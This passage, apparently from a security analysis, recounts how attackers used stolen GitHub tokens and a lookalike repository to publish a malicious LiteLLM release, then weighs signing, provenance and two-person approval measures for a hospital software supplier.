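The first press reports gave a different origin for the GitHub tokens. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator, relying on LiteLLM's early statements, reported that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server, where Claude Code had exposed them. Wang's analysis supersedes that explanation. Wang writes that some of the company's early assumptions were wrong or incomplete.

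### How the pipeline signed a malicious release

LiteLLM built its releases from a separate repository, the "releaser", which downloaded the source code and packaged it. The attacker proposed a change that would make the releaser download the code from the attacker's own repository. They couldn't get approval to merge it because LiteLLM let very few accounts approve changes there. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change directly.

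The new source was Berri-AI/litellm, while the real project is BerriAI/litellm. The official source code of version 1.107.0 on GitHub stayed clean throughout.

LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and the account on the office laptop to approve it. Earlier that week, it had temporarily relaxed this rule to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Help Net Security reports that the attacker also deleted the workflow's records from a third account, which left investigators with fewer logs.

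The pipeline then ran as usual. LiteLLM acknowledges that the pipeline itself built, signed and published the malicious version. The attacker didn't need to steal the signing key or a PyPI token.

TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that attackers added three files to the LiteLLM package without changing the application's code. The files ran whenever Python started, even if the user was only checking for the malware. They collected cloud credentials, keys for AI services and the login files of coding assistants such as Codex and Claude.

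### Detection, removal and downloads

According to TecnoAndroid, several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication. LiteLLM itself learned of it more than an hour later.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images follow, including the one labelled "latest" |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
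| 13:20 to 13:23 | PyPI blocks it (Wiz and LiteLLM give slightly different times) |
| 13:51 | The images are no longer available from GitHub's container registry |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images from Docker Hub |

Fixed version tags gave no protection to people who used "latest", because that label is supposed to move to each new release.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. He also writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but the count can't support that because, as in March, there were probably fewer victims than downloads. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the count comes from ClickPy, which tracks PyPI downloads, so it probably leaves out the container images.

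Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week. At an even rate, there would have been roughly 230,000 downloads while the malicious version was available, and about a fifth of them would have been of that version. That is a smaller share than PyPI estimated for the March attack. More users may have pinned their versions since then, but the time of day could also explain some of the difference.

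About four and a half hours later, Wiz saw the thieves testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could run. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, when Martin's article appeared.

### Whether checking the source name would have helped

The container image's build records listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source, according to Help Net Security. A program that compared this name with the correct one, which has no hyphen, would have rejected the image, but a person might well have missed the difference.

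The check would have worked only because the attacker left the lookalike name in the record. The attacker controlled the release workflow, so if one of its steps wrote the name, they could have made it write the real one. A record signed by the build service would have been harder to falsify, but it might not have included the lookalike. Such a record identifies the repository where the workflow ran, which was LiteLLM's real releaser. SLSA doesn't require a complete list of what the workflow downloaded, even at build level 3.

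The attacker could also have put the malware in the official repository and built it from there. The source name would then have been correct, but the attacker would have had to leave a malicious commit in public, where researchers could find it.

Common tools rarely check whether a package came from the expected repository unless someone sets that up. The usual Python and JavaScript installers don't require users to specify the expected repository. npm can verify attestations on request, but a valid attestation from the wrong repository still passes. GitHub's verification command is stricter because the user has to name the expected owner or repository. For a LiteLLM image, however, the user would again have had to name the releaser's repository.

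A rule that accepts only images built from the tagged commit can also reject legitimate releases. When one of LiteLLM's images failed to build at version 1.86.0, the company patched the build file and built that image from a different commit, so a user following this rule would have rejected it.

Comparing contents would have been more reliable than comparing names. The official source had none of the three added files, so comparing against a rebuild from that source would have revealed them, whatever the attacker had written in the build record.

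### LiteLLM's changes to signing

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. According to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*, users should trust the old key only for images published before version 1.107.0. Since 15 November, the company has signed its releases with short-lived Sigstore certificates, so it no longer has a long-term signing key to protect.

The guide tells users to check that the certificate names LiteLLM's release workflow on the main branch of the releaser repository. This check would expose an image signed by any other workflow, but it probably wouldn't stop a repeat of October's attack, in which the attacker changed the release workflow in that same repository. The certificate also doesn't name the repository that supplied the source code.

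Some platforms can't make even this check without extra work. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers, a customer can install a program that refuses images without the right certificate. Google's built-in check, Binary Authorization, needs a fixed public key, so it can't verify the new signatures. Amazon's cloud doesn't verify them natively when a customer deploys an image, so customers have to add the check to their own pipelines.

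In a post dated 2 November, LiteLLM also announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a slower-moving version with long-term support. Fewer urgent releases would give the company less reason to relax its approval rule again.

### Approval that an owner can't override

The relaxed rule made the October attack harder to notice, but restoring the original rule wouldn't be enough. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to loosen or remove it, and thinks the attacker used two engineers' accounts instead to avoid conspicuous log entries. The restrictions on the releaser had the same weakness. They blocked the attacker's first attempt, but the attacker then used the owner's token to turn them off.

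Two-person approval still works after an owner's account is stolen only if at least one approval is outside that account's control. Some registries can provide such an approval. For example, npm's staged publishing requires a second login factor, which a stolen GitHub token can't supply.

Fernhill could also ask its users to enforce the rule. It would sign each release twice, once in the release workflow and once with a key on a hardware device that a staff member keeps. The hospitals' software would refuse a package with only one signature. An intruder with full control of Fernhill's GitHub organisation could produce the workflow's signature but not the other, and couldn't change the list of keys that the hospitals accept. The Update Framework, a published design for secure software updates, supports such rules, for example by requiring signatures from any two people in a group of three.

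At Fernhill, the person with the device would need to rebuild the package from the official source on another machine and compare the two packages before signing. Someone who checked only LiteLLM's version number and the successful build would have signed 1.107.0. Rebuilding and comparing might take an hour for each release, and an urgent fix would have to wait if the other key holders were on holiday.

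Withdrawing a bad release should take fewer people than publishing one. LiteLLM's images stayed on Docker Hub for almost an hour after PyPI had blocked the package, partly because the company had to wake the people who had access. Fernhill could let any staff member withdraw a release and still require two to publish one.

### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance on AI supply chains recommends many of these measures but mostly doesn't specify how strictly to apply them. In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-218A, voluntary guidance that adapts its general advice on secure software development to generative AI. It recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and track the data's origin when possible.

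In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends that organisations verify datasets with hashes, sign the original version and have anyone who changes it later sign the change. If Fernhill did this with its referral letters, a contractor's false labels would carry the contractor's signature. The signature wouldn't stop anyone from training on them, but it would show whose other labels to check.

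The eight-country guidance of March 2026 describes hidden code and poisoned weights. A signature over the whole model helps against these only if the intruder acted after Fernhill signed it. If the intruder acted earlier, the signature would cover the tampered files too. Fernhill would therefore have to test the model and scan its files first, then sign only the exact version that passed.
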